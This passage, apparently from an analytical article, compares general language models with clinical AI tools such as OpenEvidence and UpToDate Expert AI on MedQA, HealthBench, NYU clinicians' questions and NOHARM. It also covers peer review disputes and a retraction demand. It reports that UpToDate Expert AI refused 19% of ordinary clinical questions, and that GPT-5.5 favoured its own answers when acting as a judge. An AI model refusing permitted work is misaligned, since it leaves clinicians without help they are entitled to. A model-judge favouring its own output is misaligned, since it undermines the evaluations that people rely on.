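The public tests were 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of graded health conversations. The additional test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT during their work. Twelve US physicians, three per answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. TechTarget reports the scores on the public tests, and the journal's *Peer Review File*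 (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) gives those on the clinicians' questions.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

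On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The timing also favoured the general models on both public tests, because the team collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and UpToDate's in November, but the general models' answers in February 2026.

The clinicians' questions are better evidence, because the team collected all of those answers in February 2026. The physicians often disagreed about individual scores (agreement was 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though usually by only one point. But all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools on average.

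A higher rate of invented facts does not explain why the tools lost. The physicians checked each answer for hallucinations and harmful content, and neither differed significantly between the systems, although 100 questions are too few to detect a modest difference. After a reviewer asked about the kinds of error, the team sorted 101 notes physicians had written on low-scoring answers. Incomplete content came up 55 times, safety-critical omissions 33 times, factual errors 20 times, and hallucinations or unsupported claims four times. OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, and its average clarity score was just 2.84. Writing notes was optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

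UpToDate Expert AI's score may reflect caution more than bad answers. It refused 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. The team left refusals out of its count of errors in low-scoring answers, which suggests that physicians had scored them low. If every refusal received a 1, the tool's other answers averaged about 3.68, in line with the general models:

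(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 ≈ 3.68

If refusals averaged 2 instead, the figure would be 3.44, still below all three general models.

### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer thought the first version had fundamental flaws. OpenAI had created HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only judge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had come first. No physicians had graded the answers. The team responded by adding the clinicians' questions and replacing GPT-4.1 with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the three general models being tested, so they were now grading their own answers as well as those of the other tools. The reviewer called this an improvement but said the physicians' scores should be the main evidence, and the team agreed.

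The same reviewer raised the possibility of contamination, where a model has seen a test's questions and answers during training. This is quite likely for MedQA and HealthBench because both are public. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the NYU questions had never been public and that the general models still did better on them. This is good evidence that contamination doesn't explain the whole result, but it may still account for some of the 25-point gap between GPT-5.2 and OpenEvidence on HealthBench.

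The team had also typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but sent them to the general models through an API, which lets one program query another. Hidden instructions or length limits on the websites could have affected the answers. The team said it had to use the websites because the tools offered no public API. It declined a suggestion to match the answers' length and format, since doctors see those features in ordinary use. Keeping those differences makes sense for a hospital choosing a product, but the results are then harder to interpret as a comparison of medical knowledge.

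The study did not assess citation quality, which the team acknowledged as a limitation. This limitation is large because checkable sources are one of the main reasons to use a clinical search tool.

### A win for OpenEvidence

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each physician received questions from their own specialty and did not know which system had written each answer. For each of five qualities, including accuracy, they said whether one answer was much better or somewhat better than the other, or whether the two were about equal.

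The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The win difference runs from −100% to 100%, and ties count only in the total. For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points. The other 40.3% were ties. Averaged over its three rivals, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7 points. That does not mean it was right 24.7% more often, because a physician can find one of two correct answers slightly more precise.

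The table gives the win differences for accuracy in the main analysis, where physicians saw no citations, and in several checks.

| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Only "much better" counts as a win | +9.6 | −12.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| The system's answer was the shorter one | +17.2 | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
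| Physicians without an OpenEvidence account | +22.6 | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| HealthBench questions | +14.1 | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |

OpenEvidence led in every row, including among physicians who did not use it and when its answer was shorter. But its lead shrank a good deal when only strong preferences counted. GPT-5.5's poor result may be partly due to length, since its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. When GPT-5.5's answer was longer, its win difference was +2.1.

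The ratings reflect impressions more than checked facts. Half of them took about two minutes or less, which left little time to read two answers, judge five qualities and look anything up. Physicians in the main analysis also gave OpenEvidence a 38.8-point lead for source quality without seeing any citations. Some answers named their sources in the text, but a good overall impression may also have raised the source-quality scores. The physicians who took part may not be typical, since only 1.2% of the 12,000 who received an invitation completed the survey.

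OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, which its users had asked between June 7 and 14, and Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded them. The company also helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It approached the researchers three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026).

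The researchers have no affiliation with OpenEvidence. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, analysed the results with the systems' names hidden, and released every question, answer and rating. These safeguards don't remove the advantage OpenEvidence gets from questions asked by its own users, for whom the company has tuned its product.

### Why the results might differ

The source of the questions may have favoured the winner in each study. The NYU questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general model, and Feng and colleagues' questions came from doctors who had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors may take different problems to each. This can't fully explain the NYU result, though, because the clinicians had put their questions to a version of GPT, and Gemini scored highest.

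Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU study, told Palmer that his hospital's questions were short and those in the other study were far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues published. None is longer than a sentence, and one is "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

HealthBench offers a more direct comparison, because both teams drew questions from it. OpenEvidence scored far below GPT-5.2 when a panel of models graded answers against written criteria, but beat GPT-5.5 when physicians compared the answers. The different grading methods could explain the reversal. Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs as the physicians and found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. However, the models mostly agreed with physicians about which system was best, so self-preference alone probably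 did not reverse the ranking. The two studies also used different samples of HealthBench, and OpenEvidence's answers in the NYU study were about nine months older.

### The call for retraction

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence publicly accused the NYU team of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". OpenEvidence wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* asking for a retraction and a public apology. The company says the researchers had asked for API access to build a competing product inside their hospital, and that the paper appeared after the company refused.

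Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and journal required. He declined to comment further, so outsiders can't easily judge the claim about API access. The team does have an interest in hospital-built models, and its paper, according to TechTarget, suggests that hospitals develop their own. That interest is a reason to examine the study closely, but it doesn't make the physicians' scores wrong, since the physicians didn't know which system had produced each answer. Bias could more easily have entered through the choice of the 100 questions. UpToDate criticised the sample as small and impossible to reproduce, and the team had published examples and its scoring guide but not the full set of questions.

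Nadler told Palmer that the study compared models trained on the test answers with one whose developers had chosen to leave them out of its training data. He is right that public exam questions are a poor way to compare systems. But the same objection applies to the perfect MedQA score that OpenEvidence advertised in September for Darwin, its newest model.

*Nature Medicine* does not appear to have retracted the paper. Both studies are also dated because OpenEvidence has announced a new default model, Osler. According to TechTarget, it answers in under five seconds.

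### Both sides could search

Neither study compared retrieval with recall. The general models had web search switched on in both, according to the *Peer Review File* and Feng and colleagues. A model with search may still answer some questions from memory, but neither team tested the same model with search switched off. The NYU result therefore doesn't show that stored knowledge beats retrieval, nor does the other result show the reverse.

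The studies compared complete products, which differed in their underlying models, hidden instructions, presentation and sources, so any of these could explain why one did better. Oermann told Palmer that retrieval can fetch the wrong references. Irrelevant passages do lower accuracy, but an open web search can fetch them too. Masanneck's team came closer to isolating the effect of the sources by changing only which websites Perplexity could search. A similar test could run one model with OpenEvidence's licensed journals, with the open web and with no search. OpenEvidence would have to cooperate, because outsiders cannot search its collection with their own models.

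### Fewer severe errors on NOHARM

The July revision of NOHARM, the benchmark built from Stanford doctors' questions to specialists, is the best evidence in favour of clinical tools. Its cases did not come from users of any product in the test. Palmer reports that the four clinical tools (OpenEvidence, Doximity's Ask, Amboss and Glass Health) made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Fortune (2026) reports that Ask came first, but the differences between the four were not statistically significant.

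UpToDate Expert AI is missing from the comparison, and the tools that took part may not be typical. Companies that expected to do badly had little reason to take part, because before they provided API access, the researchers had already tested major clinical tools by hand, sent each company its own results, and published sample cases and the grading rules.

Most of the severe errors on NOHARM were omissions, so the tools' advantage probably came more from omitting less than from inventing fewer facts. But the NYU physicians noted safety-critical omissions more often for OpenEvidence than for any other system. Different types of question may explain the conflict, or OpenEvidence may have improved between February and July.

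### Doses, difficult cases and patients

Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

This division makes sense for belotrine's dose, which a search can easily find, and for the man with double vision, whose disease someone has to suspect before they can search for it. But it is one doctor's habit, and neither June study tested whether it works better than using one system for everything. A general model with search can also look up a dose, and the clinical tools did well on NOHARM's difficult cases.

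Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to say that any of these systems, specialised or general, improves patients' outcomes. Rodman regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works, and he doubts that people expect a reference work to improve outcomes.

A randomised trial would be the most convincing test, but Jonathan Chen, one of the NOHARM researchers, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than such trials can finish. Oermann and Nadler, who disagree about almost everything else here, both want large studies of real patients. Oermann would follow the patients of doctors with and without access to language models. Nadler would compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths across health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Chen's colleague Ethan Goh warns that many other factors could distort such comparisons. A hospital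 that buys a tool early may also have more staff or healthier patients, so its readmissions could be lower even if the tool doesn't help.
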